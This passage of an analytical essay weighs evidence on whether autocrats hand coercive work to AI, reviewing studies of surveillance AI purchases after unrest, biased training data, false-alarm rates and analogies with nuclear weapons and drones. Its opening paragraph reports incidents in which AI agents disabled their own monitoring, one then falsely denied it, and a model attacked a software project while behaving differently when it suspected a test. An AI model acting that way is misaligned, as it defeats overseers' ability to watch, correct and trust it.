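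Events in 2026 make machine failure look more likely than these arguments alone would. In October, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, and that one had then falsely denied doing so. That month, the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* described a test in which a model attacked a real software project, though when researchers asked it separately, it often called such attacks harmful. Newer models attacked less but more often remarked that the situation was a test, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret. These cases suggest that capable agents can work against their supervisors even when no one has sabotaged them, and that a ruler could learn little by asking a system what it would do. But they don't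 show how often such failures happen, and they involved software agents, some of them running without their usual safeguards. A simple armed drone would probably fail in other ways.

### A thousand false alarms for each real threat

A machine with no aims of its own can still harm the ruler by making mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold for issuing a warning. With a low threshold, the system catches more opponents but also many harmless people, who may come to hate the regime. Raising the threshold spares harmless people but lets real opponents go undetected. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

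Besides the case of one threat in ten thousand people, they consider a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99% accurate for both groups, it flags an average of 9.9 of the ten threats and 1% of the 999,990 harmless people, or about 10,000, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other two rows use invented figures to show what happens as the threshold rises.

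| Share of threats / harmless people flagged | Threats caught | Harmless people flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 70% / 0.1% | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 40% / 0.01% | 4 | 100 | 4% |

Even at its strictest setting, the system flags 25 harmless people for each real threat and misses six of the ten threats. To catch nearly all ten and have half of its flags be correct, it would have to clear 99.999% of the harmless population.

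Errors do more harm when the system has more autonomy. If it acts alone at the first setting, 10,000 harmless people lose a train ticket, a job or their freedom. If officers first spend half an hour checking each alert, the system loses its speed, because the checks take 5,000 hours, or more than six working days for a hundred officers. Anastasopoulos and Lian do not expect better technology to end the dilemma, because real threats will stay rare and people will keep changing their behaviour to avoid detection.

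Their arithmetic depends on rebels being rare, and a regime in danger may face many more of them. If 1% of the same million people join a revolt, a 99% accurate system flags 9,900 rebels and 9,900 others, so half its alerts are correct. The share is higher still when the threat comes from elites. If a ruler monitors 200 senior officials and five are plotting, the system would probably flag all five and about two innocent colleagues. Many dictators have purged officials who were less likely to be guilty. The dilemma is therefore most severe for a regime that faces little unrest and wants to predict popular dissent, and mildest for a ruler who faces open revolt or fears his own officials.

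The weak point of the elite case is its assumption that AI is accurate. A system has few past plots to learn from, and senior officials probably know how the regime watches them. Anastasopoulos and Lian find AI much more dependable when the state already has a suspect and only needs to confirm that person's identity.

### Training data from frightened people

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression makes AI worse at recognising dissent. People who fear punishment censor themselves or speak in code, so the records that the AI learns from contain fewer examples of real dissent. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". An earlier summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), used the name "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

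Yang tested this on censorship in China. As Farrell describes it, the study used a model from an unnamed Chinese social media company to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurate the AI was. The drop was larger in political crises, when people suddenly wrote what they had been keeping to themselves. Adding more data from China hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users had less to fear, improved accuracy significantly. An autocracy's censors may therefore do better if people elsewhere can speak freely.

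The foreign data may not solve the problem. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, points out that people on Western platforms use different slang and codes, and reports that studies simulating the use of foreign data found it did not make up for biased domestic data. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese users of those platforms to write plainly so that the regime cannot collect examples of coded speech there.

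Law also shows how far delegation has gone in censorship. After microphones caught Xi and Putin discussing long life in September 2025, a user joked about it to a colleague on the messaging app WeChat, but the message never arrived. A machine blocked it without human involvement, and a mistake would have blocked only a joke. People still make the final decision on ambiguous posts.

Yang's experiment measures how accurately an AI classifies text, not whether regimes adopt AI or delegate work to it. The finding should also apply to other systems that infer what people think or plan. It should apply much less to facial recognition, since self-censorship does not change a face. The finding is also a reason to keep human informants. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, note that control in China still depends on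 a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. These people can hear complaints that others are afraid to post.

A ruler who may fall this month would worry much more about missed threats than about false alarms. False alarms do much of their harm slowly, as people who have suffered unfairly lose patience with the regime. Missing the slogans of a new revolt is a more immediate danger, and by Yang's account the system misses most when a revolt is new. The data problem should therefore make a frightened ruler wary of relying on machines to predict what people are about to do.

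A ruler who is willing to use indiscriminate violence has much less reason to avoid machines that use force. A robot with orders to clear a square does not need to tell rebels from bystanders if the ruler is willing to hurt both. Many rulers would hesitate to give such an order, since killing bystanders can turn a protest into a revolution. But a ruler who has decided to give it cares much more about obedience than accuracy. Human soldiers are also more likely to refuse this order than any other, so machines would have their greatest advantage here.

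### Who would tell the ruler

These dangers can restrain a ruler only if he has heard of them. In the condition for delegating from the previous section, the true chance of machine failure determines whether the ruler survives, but he chooses based on what he believes that chance is.

In an autocracy, bad news about machines does not easily reach the leader. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe local officials who hide incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Vendors overstate how reliable their products are. The leader receives the results as figures that look objective, and he may mistake them for knowledge. Farrell adds that people in autocracies have far fewer ways to criticise a system openly, so its errors can reinforce themselves for longer. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute published their failures, but a supplier to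 a dictator might well think it safer not to publish its own.

Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that AI could reduce the principal-agent problem, in which a government depends on people whose interests differ from its own. Cameras may well bypass officials who would play down a riot, but reports about the cameras still come from the people who bought, certified and run them, all of whom look better if the cameras work.

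China has some formal channels for such information. Since March 2022, major online platforms have had to register their recommendation algorithms with the state and file assessments of them. But the companies write those assessments themselves, and the rule covers services that can sway public opinion, not weapons.

A ruler who judges by precedent will also probably underestimate the risk of machine failure and delegate too much. Every autocrat knows of generals or party rivals who overthrew a ruler, but Svolik's data contain no leader who fell because a machine failed.

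Officers who expect to lose their posts to robots have a strong reason to warn the ruler that the robots will betray him. They may be right, but the more he fears a coup, the less he will believe them.

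## Statistical studies of unrest and purchases of surveillance AI

Researchers cannot observe what a ruler believes about machine failure, but they can study government records of police purchases. If insecurity makes regimes turn to AI, police should buy more of it after unrest. A team of four economists tested this prediction, first within China and then in trade between countries. Their studies measure adoption of AI, although one result, on police hiring, comes closer to measuring delegation.

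### Counting unrest and contracts

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched news reports of unrest in China with security agencies' contracts for AI. The reports came from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract the type, place and date of each event from news around the world. The economists found 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and assigned each to a prefecture, which is usually a city and the countryside around it.

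The contracts came from a finance ministry database of almost three million government purchases between 2013 and 2019. The economists compared the sellers with a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI and found 28,023 contracts between these firms and the police or other security agencies. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

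The counts of unrest and of contracts are both imprecise. "Unrest" includes demands, such as calls for material aid or a change of leader, and threats, such as boycott threats. Protests make up only about a quarter of the events in an average prefecture. The contracts include purchases by "smart city" offices, which also do ordinary urban management. The main analysis leaves out provincial governments' contracts, although Xinjiang's provincial government issued almost 40% of the security contracts for AI there. It therefore misses many purchases in a region where, according to Carrozza and colleagues, the state combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor Uyghurs.

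A more obvious worry is that censorship distorts the counts of unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, which may help Beijing learn what local officials would rather hide. Their counts also resemble those from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster outside the censors' control, and their results are similar for protests, demands and threats, although these differ in sensitivity. These are reasonable answers on whether unrest leads to purchases, but weaker ones on whether AI then reduces unrest, because a government that gets better at surveillance may also get better at keeping protests out of the news.

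### Purchases in the quarter after unrest

The economists compare each prefecture with itself over time rather than with other prefectures, since a big, rich city may have both more protests and more money for cameras. They also subtract any change that the whole country saw in the same quarter. Statisticians call these adjustments fixed effects. Suppose a prefecture usually signs two AI contracts a quarter but signs four after a quarter of unusual unrest. If prefectures across the country signed one more than usual at the same time, the economists would attribute only one of the two extra contracts to the unrest.

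After these adjustments, Beraja and colleagues found that when a prefecture had 18.5 more events of unrest in a quarter, its security agencies signed about 0.7 more contracts for facial-recognition AI in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. This is an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases for each standard deviation of unrest, where a standard deviation measures how widely a number typically varies. Allowing for chance, the true effect is probably between 0.11 and 0.29 standard deviations.

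(The conversion into events and contracts is rough. The article's equation uses purchases per head, while its table of results counts contracts. Its average of 2.4 events per prefecture and quarter would also add up to almost 20,000 events, about twice the total it reports.)

Prefectures average 2.4 events, so most probably never see a rise of 18. The estimate may depend a good deal on a few prefectures with a lot of unrest, and it is a poor guide to how an ordinary police chief reacts to a single strike.

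Purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before unrest, rose sharply in the quarter after it and then fell back. This makes it unlikely that the police were buying more regardless of unrest. It also differs from what one would expect if the regime bought in calm times to prepare for a crisis. Unrest in one quarter makes unrest in the next more likely, so the agencies may have bought because they expected more of it.

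The agencies also bought about 5,400 more high-resolution cameras for the same rise in unrest, compared with a quarterly average of about 2,100. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that the police meant to use the AI, which needs good pictures, and were not just trying to impress their superiors. It is some evidence for that, although the new cameras might also have impressed superiors.

### Weather as a source of chance

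Comparing a prefecture with itself does not remove every rival explanation. A wave of migration into a city, for instance, could cause both protests and a bigger police budget. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to identify unrest that happened partly by chance.

The researchers first use the weather in each prefecture to predict how much unrest it had. They then check whether the police bought more facial-recognition AI after quarters in which the weather predicted more unrest. If weather affects these purchases only by affecting unrest, then any link between the predicted unrest and the purchases must be due to unrest. The weather is what economists call an instrument.

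China is so large and varied that no single kind of weather would predict unrest everywhere, so the economists gave an algorithm 18 weather measurements, including rain, fog, wind speed and visibility. The algorithm could combine these with one another and with a marker for unrest elsewhere in China that day, and it kept the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The best predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. A storm could affect unrest by keeping protesters at home, slowing down the police or causing hardship that officials then handle badly.

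With the weather method, one standard deviation more unrest leads to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations more AI purchases, or about 1.2 to 1.3 contracts. That is almost twice the simpler estimate of 0.20, but it is probably too high. The algorithm splits the data at random, so its result depends on the random number used to start it. With 100 different starting numbers, the economists got a median of 0.24, and their headline estimate was higher than about 87 of the results. The weather method therefore supports the simpler estimate but gives little reason to believe in a much larger one.

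The method fails if storms lead to purchases other than through their effect on unrest. For example, a flooded city might buy a new urban-management system, which the study could count as a security contract. Controlling for local income and government revenue hardly changes the results. Weather on its own, without unrest elsewhere, also did not predict purchases. This is stronger evidence, because purchases caused by storm damage should occur whether or not anyone was protesting in another province.

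Weather alone did not strongly predict unrest. The prediction relies on unrest elsewhere in China, which is not random in the way that thunder is. Two prefectures with the same failing industry might well have protests on the same day and similar reasons to buy surveillance systems. Subtracting national changes in each quarter removes only part of this problem.

The data and code are public as *Replication Data for: 'AI-tocracy'*, but no independent replication appears to have been published. Rerunning the code with other statistical choices would show whether the result holds. Checking whether GDELT counts Chinese unrest correctly would require repeating the analysis with a different record of protests.

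### Fewer recruits and more desk jobs

Police departments that bought more AI hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of their new recruits took desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. In the article's appendix, an increase of one standard deviation in AI contracts is associated with about six fewer recruits a year, compared with an average of 59, and with a rise of four to five percentage points in the share of desk jobs. Chance could explain the drop in hiring, but the evidence for the shift to desk jobs is stronger.

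This is the closest either study comes to delegation. A patrol officer watches a street, recognises people and decides whether to stop them. If cameras replace some patrols, machines take over the watching and recognising, while officers at desks interpret the results and decide what to do. This is delegation at the lowest level, identification. The hiring figures give no evidence that a system recommended arrests or acted on its own.

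Even so, a ruler who worries about defection might like the change, because fewer officers would face a crowd and more would work where their superiors can watch them. But police still have to make arrests in person, and a department with fewer patrol officers depends more on each of them.

An autocracy might also buy surveillance AI to save on wages, even if its police are perfectly loyal. Beraja told Olvera (2024), in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, that AI offers poor autocracies the deterrent effect of a patrol without the need to pay for or manage one. The hiring data can't distinguish this motive from distrust of the police, because both would lead a government to recruit fewer people.

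The direction of causation is also less clear here than for purchases, because the economists did not use the weather to test the hiring result. A department might have bought AI because it struggled to find recruits. The result also links hiring to AI purchases, not directly to unrest. If both estimates are causal, a quarter with 18 or 19 extra events would lead to about one fewer recruit the following year. Local police in China may have been replacing some patrols with machines in the 2010s, but unrest seems to have had little effect on how fast they did so.

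### Whether the systems reduce unrest

Fear of unrest should push a ruler toward surveillance AI more strongly if the AI reduces unrest. Comparing places with more and less AI can't show whether it does, because the places with the most AI are often those that had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather again, testing whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it in prefectures that had already bought a lot of AI.

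In such weather, unrest rose about a quarter less in prefectures with one standard deviation more security AI. Where agencies had also bought many cameras, the paper reports a reduction of about half, though the coefficients in its table imply 60% to 70%. Cameras without AI made no difference.

The economists ruled out several other explanations. AI in hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply have both more technology and less unrest. The pattern was not explained by a history of unrest or by local leaders' good prospects of promotion. The estimate hardly changed when the economists added police hiring to the analysis, so extra officers probably do not explain why prefectures with more AI were calmer.

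The evidence for AI without extra cameras is weak, though. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anything from nothing to about half. The result for AI and cameras together is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. In average weather, prefectures with large stocks of both had about a quarter of a standard deviation more unrest than the model would otherwise predict. The published coefficients imply that they had less unrest only when the weather was at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to unrest than average. This is probably because prefectures bought both when trouble was growing. The study therefore shows that unrest reacts less to the weather where there is more AI, but not that AI made these places calmer overall.

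Carrozza and colleagues point out that incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital surveillance has expanded, according to the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests. In 2022 people in many parts of the country demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns and eventually criticised the central leadership directly. This does not contradict the weather result, since there might have been even more protests without AI. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Still, a ruler in Beijing sees the protests that happened and not the ones that AI prevented, so he may think the systems less effective than an economist would.

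The systems may also work partly by bluff. Steven Feldstein, who studies surveillance at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, interviewed staff at security agencies around the world. He told Olvera that agencies often exaggerate the power of their systems and that security forces often fail to share data with one another. If people stay home because they believe a camera will recognise them, the camera deters them even if nobody looks at the footage. Bluffing is least reliable in a mass revolt, when people may stop caring whether a camera sees them or may expect the police to have too many people to pursue.

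### Whose insecurity the contracts measure

The buyers in the Chinese study are local agencies, and the threat is local protest. A prefecture's police chief risks losing a promotion or a job rather than control of China, and buying a well-known technology after a protest is an easy way to show superiors that something is being done. The purchases may therefore reflect officials' fear of their superiors as much as fear of revolution.

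Subtracting the nationwide change in each quarter is the right way to isolate the effect of local unrest, but it also removes much of the information about the national leadership. If Xi Jinping became worried one spring and ordered every province to buy more cameras, the subtraction would remove the part of the increase that was common to all provinces.

The data do not cover threats from elites, which give a ruler the simplest motive for replacing people with machines. GDELT counts demands and boycotts but would rarely pick up a plot among generals. Foreign threats are also missing, because wars and sanctions affect the whole country and the economists left out the few events that they could place only at the national or international level.

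### Buying from China in a year of unrest

Unrest in China also helps supply other rulers with AI. Beraja and colleagues followed facial-recognition firms that won their first security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting as firms that won other government contracts in places with similar unrest. Police contracts can give a firm money and large amounts of training data, and the firm can use both to build products for other customers.

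In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues then studied who buys such products abroad. The study first came out in 2023, and the figures here are from the 2025 version. They started with sources that Feldstein had collected for a Carnegie report on AI surveillance, then searched the websites and news coverage of almost 3,000 companies. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had the most export deals, 250, followed by the United States with 215.

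They divided the importers by Polity score, a common rating of how democratic a country is, and classed countries scoring below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies. For each country and year, they recorded whether it had made at least one surveillance-AI deal with a Chinese firm. They then compared each country's years of unrest with its calmer years, again using fixed effects.

In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance that a country would buy surveillance AI from China in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is a large rise because these countries averaged 2.2 such deals over the 14 years studied, which means they bought in at most about one year in six on average. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and mature democracies did not buy more when unrest increased.

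| Imports in the year of unrest | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese surveillance AI, autocracies and weak democracies | 0.073 to 0.097 | 0.041 to 0.048 |
| Chinese surveillance AI, mature democracies | −0.074 to −0.055 | 0.049 to 0.053 |
| US surveillance AI, autocracies and weak democracies | 0.110 to 0.236 | 0.139 to 0.152 |
| Other advanced technology from China, autocracies and weak democracies | 0.023 to 0.056 | 0.061 to 0.071 |

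The standard error measures how far chance could have moved an estimate, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. By that test, the estimates in the first row barely rule out zero, except the lowest, which does not rule it out. This result is much less certain than the one for Chinese prefectures.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that regimes facing unrest turn specifically to Chinese surveillance AI, because they find no significant rise in purchases of American surveillance AI or of other Chinese technology. The table supports this only weakly, since the study could easily have missed a rise in either. The American estimates are so imprecise that they are compatible both with no effect and with a larger effect than the one for Chinese surveillance AI. The estimates for other Chinese technology do not rule out an effect as large as the one for Chinese surveillance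 AI.

The timing is also less informative than in the Chinese study, where purchases came a quarter after the unrest. Here both fall in the same calendar year, so a deal in March and a protest in October count as going together, even though the protest might be a reaction to the cameras. The absence of a rise in earlier years makes a slow build-up less likely, but it can't show which came first within the year.

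The measure of unrest is a bigger problem. In the trade study, it covers 12 of GDELT's 20 broad types of event, including protests and demands but also sanctions, investigations, coercion, assault and fighting. One sample headline reports that police in Laos arrested eight activists who were planning to protest, and another reports the arrest of two Tibetan monks. Both describe actions by the state, so a year with high measured unrest may be one in which the government was cracking down, and governments could be expected to buy surveillance systems during crackdowns. Including sanctions and fighting could also bring in foreign threats. The study probably measures a mixture of mass threat, foreign threat and the regime's response to both.

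News attention could also create a false link between unrest and purchases, since both datasets depend on public reports. If journalists pay more attention to a country in a given year, they may report more of both its protests and its contracts. Extra attention should have the same effect in mature democracies, but they show no such rise. Firms also announce some deals with unpopular governments, including a Chinese firm's deal with Saudi Arabia and an American firm's deal with Kuwait. But the data would miss any deals that both sides kept secret, and frightened rulers may make more of these.

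### Weapons for people as well as machines

When the economists repeated the analysis with Chinese weapons in place of Chinese AI, they found a similar rise in imports by autocracies and weak democracies in years of unrest. Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction did not rise in those years, so closer ties with Beijing alone do not explain the pattern.

Rifles and armoured vehicles are used by human forces, so if unrest raises purchases of both weapons and AI, frightened regimes may simply want more of every coercive tool. In that case, the rise in AI purchases isn't evidence that they prefer machines to soldiers. A study would show a shift toward machines only if it found that AI's share of spending on coercion grew after unrest, or that spending on human forces fell. The Chinese hiring data provide weak evidence of such a shift, but the arms data provide none.

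Rulers who bought AI in years of unrest also seem to have been tightening control in other ways. Beraja and colleagues found that elections became less fair and less open in the autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese AI during unrest. They think it more likely that the imports and the decline both came from the same effort to strengthen control, and do not claim that the AI caused the decline. In a small comparison, one of 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 lighter importers. A gap that wide would appear by chance almost one time in five if imports made no difference.

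### Whether autocracies prefer Chinese AI

The economists also found that China sells surveillance AI disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. These countries were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to make an AI deal with China, relative to China's sales of other advanced technology. American exports did not show this pattern.

Unver and Ertan (2022), in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, used three datasets, from Stanford University, the Carnegie Endowment and the World Bank, to test whether regime type predicts where a country gets its AI. They found no such link for Chinese exports, which went to countries of many kinds and income levels, but did find one for American exports, which went mainly to a smaller group of wealthy countries. They also found that more countries imported surveillance and policing AI from the United States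 than from China.

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Unver and Ertan ask which countries buy AI from China. The economists ask whether autocracies buy more AI from China than expected from their purchases of other Chinese technology. China could sell AI to every kind of government, as Unver and Ertan find, and still sell a disproportionate amount to autocracies.

The tilt toward autocracies also depends partly on the deals that the economists added to those from the Carnegie sources, which overlap with one of Unver and Ertan's datasets. When the economists used only the Carnegie deals, the tilt shrank from 22 to about 17 percentage points and could have been due to chance. (The appendix prints the same Chinese figures for a different sample, of deals from 2017 or earlier, so one set may be a mistake.) The link with unrest doesn't depend on the added deals,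 because it is almost the same size without them.

Carrozza and colleagues also describe a wide range of buyers. Myanmar's military rulers want Chinese-style surveillance, and so do the governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia, which are democratic to varying degrees. The researchers suggest that these governments all want more control over their populations, whatever their ideology. If so, buying from China is weak evidence that a government fears unrest, and the timing of its purchases is better evidence.

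Studies also disagree about what happens after the purchase. *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* covers 2010 to 2020 and finds that imports of Chinese AI and other high technology are not associated with democratic decline. Where importers of Chinese AI became more autocratic, so did importers of American AI. This partly matches the economists' results, which also show a decline, though a less certain one, among autocracies and weak democracies that bought American AI during unrest. The economists reach a different result on China mainly because they looked only at imports in years of unrest. A government that buys cameras in a quiet year may well want them for traffic or ordinary crime.

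None of these studies separates personalist from party-based regimes. In the trade study, communist-ruled Laos and the Saudi monarchy belong to the same group as elected governments with weak institutions. The results could therefore combine a strong reaction to unrest among personalist rulers with a weak one among party-based regimes, or the reverse.

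## How personalist and party-based regimes have handled other coercive tools

No published study appears to compare how much authority personalist and party-based regimes give to AI. The closest research is on digital repression, the use of the internet, phones and AI to watch, censor and intimidate people. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright combined expert ratings of six practices, such as monitoring social media and shutting down the internet, into a yearly score for each dictatorship. None of the six concerns which decisions are left to machines. In a chapter for Ogden and Hagen's *Digital Repression* (2023), Frantz and Kendall-Taylor considered whether democracy, technical capacity and wealth explain why some states use these practices more than others. They did not consider personalism, and they called the research "nascent".

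The scores show no obvious divide between personalist regimes and the rest. North Korea, Turkmenistan, the Saudi monarchy and China are among the regimes with the highest averages for 2000 to 2017. Belarus, where Alexander Lukashenko has ruled with few checks since 1994, scores far lower. But the ranking doesn't adjust for other differences between these countries, which could hide an effect of personalism.

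Researchers can already measure personalism year by year. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* lists eight signs of it, including personal control of the security apparatus, a new paramilitary group and promotion based on loyalty alone. But nobody has collected a matching record of what each regime's AI systems are allowed to do. The nearest substitute is the record of older tools that raised similar problems for rulers. Nuclear weapons and armed drones offered the prospect of force with fewer soldiers, and secret police forces gave rulers information at the risk of creating a rival.

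### Nuclear weapons

Earlier studies of who seeks nuclear weapons compared democracies with autocracies and found little difference. Way and Weeks (2014) argued in *Making It Personal* that this comparison hid a large difference among autocracies. The figures here come from their 2012 draft, which covers 1946 to 2009.

For most of the period, Way and Weeks measured personalism with eight questions, such as whether high office depended on the leader's favour and whether the leader controlled the security forces. The measure depends more on the leader than on the regime, so Stalin and Mao count as personalist, while Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin, who later led the same parties, do not. Experts disagree about when some weapons programmes began, so Way and Weeks used two lists of dates.

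| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which personalist regimes pursued the bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| Years in which all other regimes did | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuit under personalist rule, relative to other regimes, after adjustments | 4.95 | 6.11 |
| Programmes started | 17 | 15 |

The third row adjusts for a country's income, material power and number of neighbours, and leaves out economies too small to be plausible candidates. "All other regimes" includes democracies, but this does not seem to explain the gap. When Way and Weeks added a separate category for non-personalist autocracies, the estimate for personalist regimes barely changed. This suggests that party and military regimes behaved more like democracies than like one-man dictatorships.

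The first three rows probably overstate how much keener personalist leaders were to start a nuclear weapons programme. A country leaves the data once it has a bomb, so one that tries for decades and fails, as Libya did from 1970 to 2003, adds more years of pursuit than one that succeeds quickly. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the chance that a country would start a programme in a given year. In one version of that model, the chance was about 2.5 times as high for personalist regimes. This estimate is a better measure of a leader's decision, but it is less certain because so few programmes were started. In the version with the weakest result, chance alone would produce such a gap almost one time in ten.

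Way and Weeks offer two explanations. The first is that personalist leaders have more to fear. They attract foreign intervention, and they cannot safely build the strong army that would deter it. Saddam Hussein, for example, was so afraid of a coup that he restricted communication between senior officers, which made it almost impossible for them to plan or train together. A nuclear programme puts military power in the hands of scientists, who are much less able than soldiers to stage a coup. Their fear of removal is well founded, since Geddes and colleagues found that personalist leaders are much more likely than party leaders to end up dead, jailed or exiled.

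The second explanation is that fewer people can object to a personalist leader's decisions. A nuclear programme is expensive and can bring sanctions, so a leader who answers to a party or a junta has to keep that group's support for years. Kim Jong Il did not need such support, so he could pay for his programme in the 1990s while many North Koreans starved.

The statistics do not measure how much each explanation contributes, which matters because the first applies well to AI and the second applies less well to its adoption. A ruler who trusts scientists more than generals might also trust programmers more than generals, especially if the enemy is foreign. A party has less reason to object to cameras than to a bomb, because cameras cost far less, take months instead of years to install and rarely bring sanctions. It would have a stronger reason to object to armed machines that obeyed only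 its general secretary, because they could be used against its own leaders.

The analogy with nuclear weapons fails on delegation. A nuclear weapon can protect a leader without being used, and a leader who builds one does not hand over decisions such as whom to arrest or whether a crowd has become dangerous. Way and Weeks therefore provide evidence that personalist leaders seek force that does not depend on a strong army, but not that they would let such a force make decisions on its own.

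An autocrat can also use a nuclear programme to please his soldiers rather than to do without them. Way and Weeks cite Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind, who argue that nuclear weapons help the Kim family keep the North Korean army's support. An autocrat might likewise buy drones because his generals want them.

### Wars and the insiders who can punish a leader

If few people can object to a personalist leader, he should also take more risks in foreign policy. Jessica Weeks tested this in her 2012 article "Strongmen and Straw Men," which compares how often different kinds of autocracies start international conflicts. Civilian regimes whose elites could remove the leader were about as cautious as democracies. Military juntas started more conflicts, as did personalist regimes, whether their leaders were military or civilian.

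Weeks argues that insiders in a party regime can punish a leader who starts a foolish war. Soviet leaders removed Khrushchev in 1964, two years after he backed down in the Cuban missile crisis, although they had other complaints. A personalist leader fills the top jobs with people who would lose power if he did. Saddam Hussein lost a war over Kuwait in 1991 but stayed in power for another 12 years.

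Juntas are harder to explain, because officers can remove the leader, yet these regimes still start more conflicts. Weeks argues that officers are more likely than civilians to see force as a solution. The effect of a check on the ruler therefore depends on what the people who can exercise it want. By the same reasoning, a junta might readily approve armed drones for the border but resist machines that guard the presidential palace, because guarding the palace gives officers power over the president.

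Handing security work to an untested AI system is also a gamble, and a party could punish a general secretary whose system failed. A personalist leader answers to fewer colleagues, which should make him more willing to try it, but he would probably suffer more if the failure cost him power. Judging by Weeks's findings, the freedom to gamble seems to outweigh that danger in decisions about war. The same may not be true of AI, because a lost war usually threatens the army first, while a malfunctioning AI guard can threaten the ruler directly.

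Insiders can also judge a war more easily than an AI system. Everyone in the leadership knows when the army has lost a province, but an agency can hide its system's mistakes for years. Party elites might therefore restrain a leader less over AI than over war, until the system fails visibly.

### Armed drones and the country that sells them

Armed drones, which some autocracies use at home, resemble AI weapons more closely than nuclear bombs do. In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) argue that repression has often failed because too many soldiers refused to fire on fellow citizens. With drones, a ruler has to persuade far fewer people, and the most loyal officials can supervise those people in one place. They quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who predicted in 2015 that regimes that distrust their people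 would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, found that regime type had no significant effect on which countries pursued or obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2010. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both. The article attributes the change to China's entry into the export market, which made drones easier to get for non-democracies in particular. This timing suggests that distrust of soldiers was not the main reason autocracies bought drones, since it should have led them to seek drones from the start.

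The same researchers' essay *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), written for Foreign Affairs and reprinted by Majalla, gives the counts. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them by 2019, and 11 of these bought from China. Nine of the 11 were not democracies when they first acquired them. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years.

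The United States had sold armed drones only to France in that period. A 1987 missile agreement restricts exports of drones that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres, and American rules from 2015 also barred buyers from using drones for unlawful force against their own people. China is not a formal member of the agreement and sets fewer conditions. Even an autocrat with an insecure hold on power would therefore have had trouble finding a seller in 2005 if he wanted drones to use against protesters.

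Purchases of AI may therefore not be a sign of insecurity. A rise in autocracies' imports could mean that their rulers became more afraid, or only that a supplier began to sell. Beraja and colleagues guard against mistaking one for the other by comparing each country's years of unrest with its calmer years, a safeguard that a comparison of regime types lacks. The drone study also found that countries seeking status, a motive that has little to do with fear of losing power, were more likely to pursue armed drones.

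Supply has since widened. Feldstein (2023), in *How Global Demand for Military Drones is Transforming International Security and Geopolitics*, argues that Iran, Israel and Turkey now drive the spread of exports. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) names Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt as China's main customers for armed drones. The list includes two monarchies and two states where the army has great power, so it is not evidence that personalist rulers buy more. The published findings compare only democracies with non-democracies.

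Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) describes surveillance systems that come largely from Chinese firms and banks, with other parts mainly from Israeli companies. Governments usually say they need these systems to fight crime, and Frantz and Kendall-Taylor cite work by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens, which found that high crime rates help explain who adopts Chinese systems. But researchers at the Institute of Development Studies who examined several African cities found little sign that the cameras reduced crime. The cameras were clustered in areas where opposition parties organise, people have protested or journalists have annoyed the government. Where a regime puts its cameras may therefore be better evidence of what it fears than its decision to buy them.

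Most of the drones in these studies had a human operator who chose the target and fired. Buying these drones reduced the number of people a ruler had to trust, but it didn't hand any decisions to a machine.

### Secret police and the kind of threat

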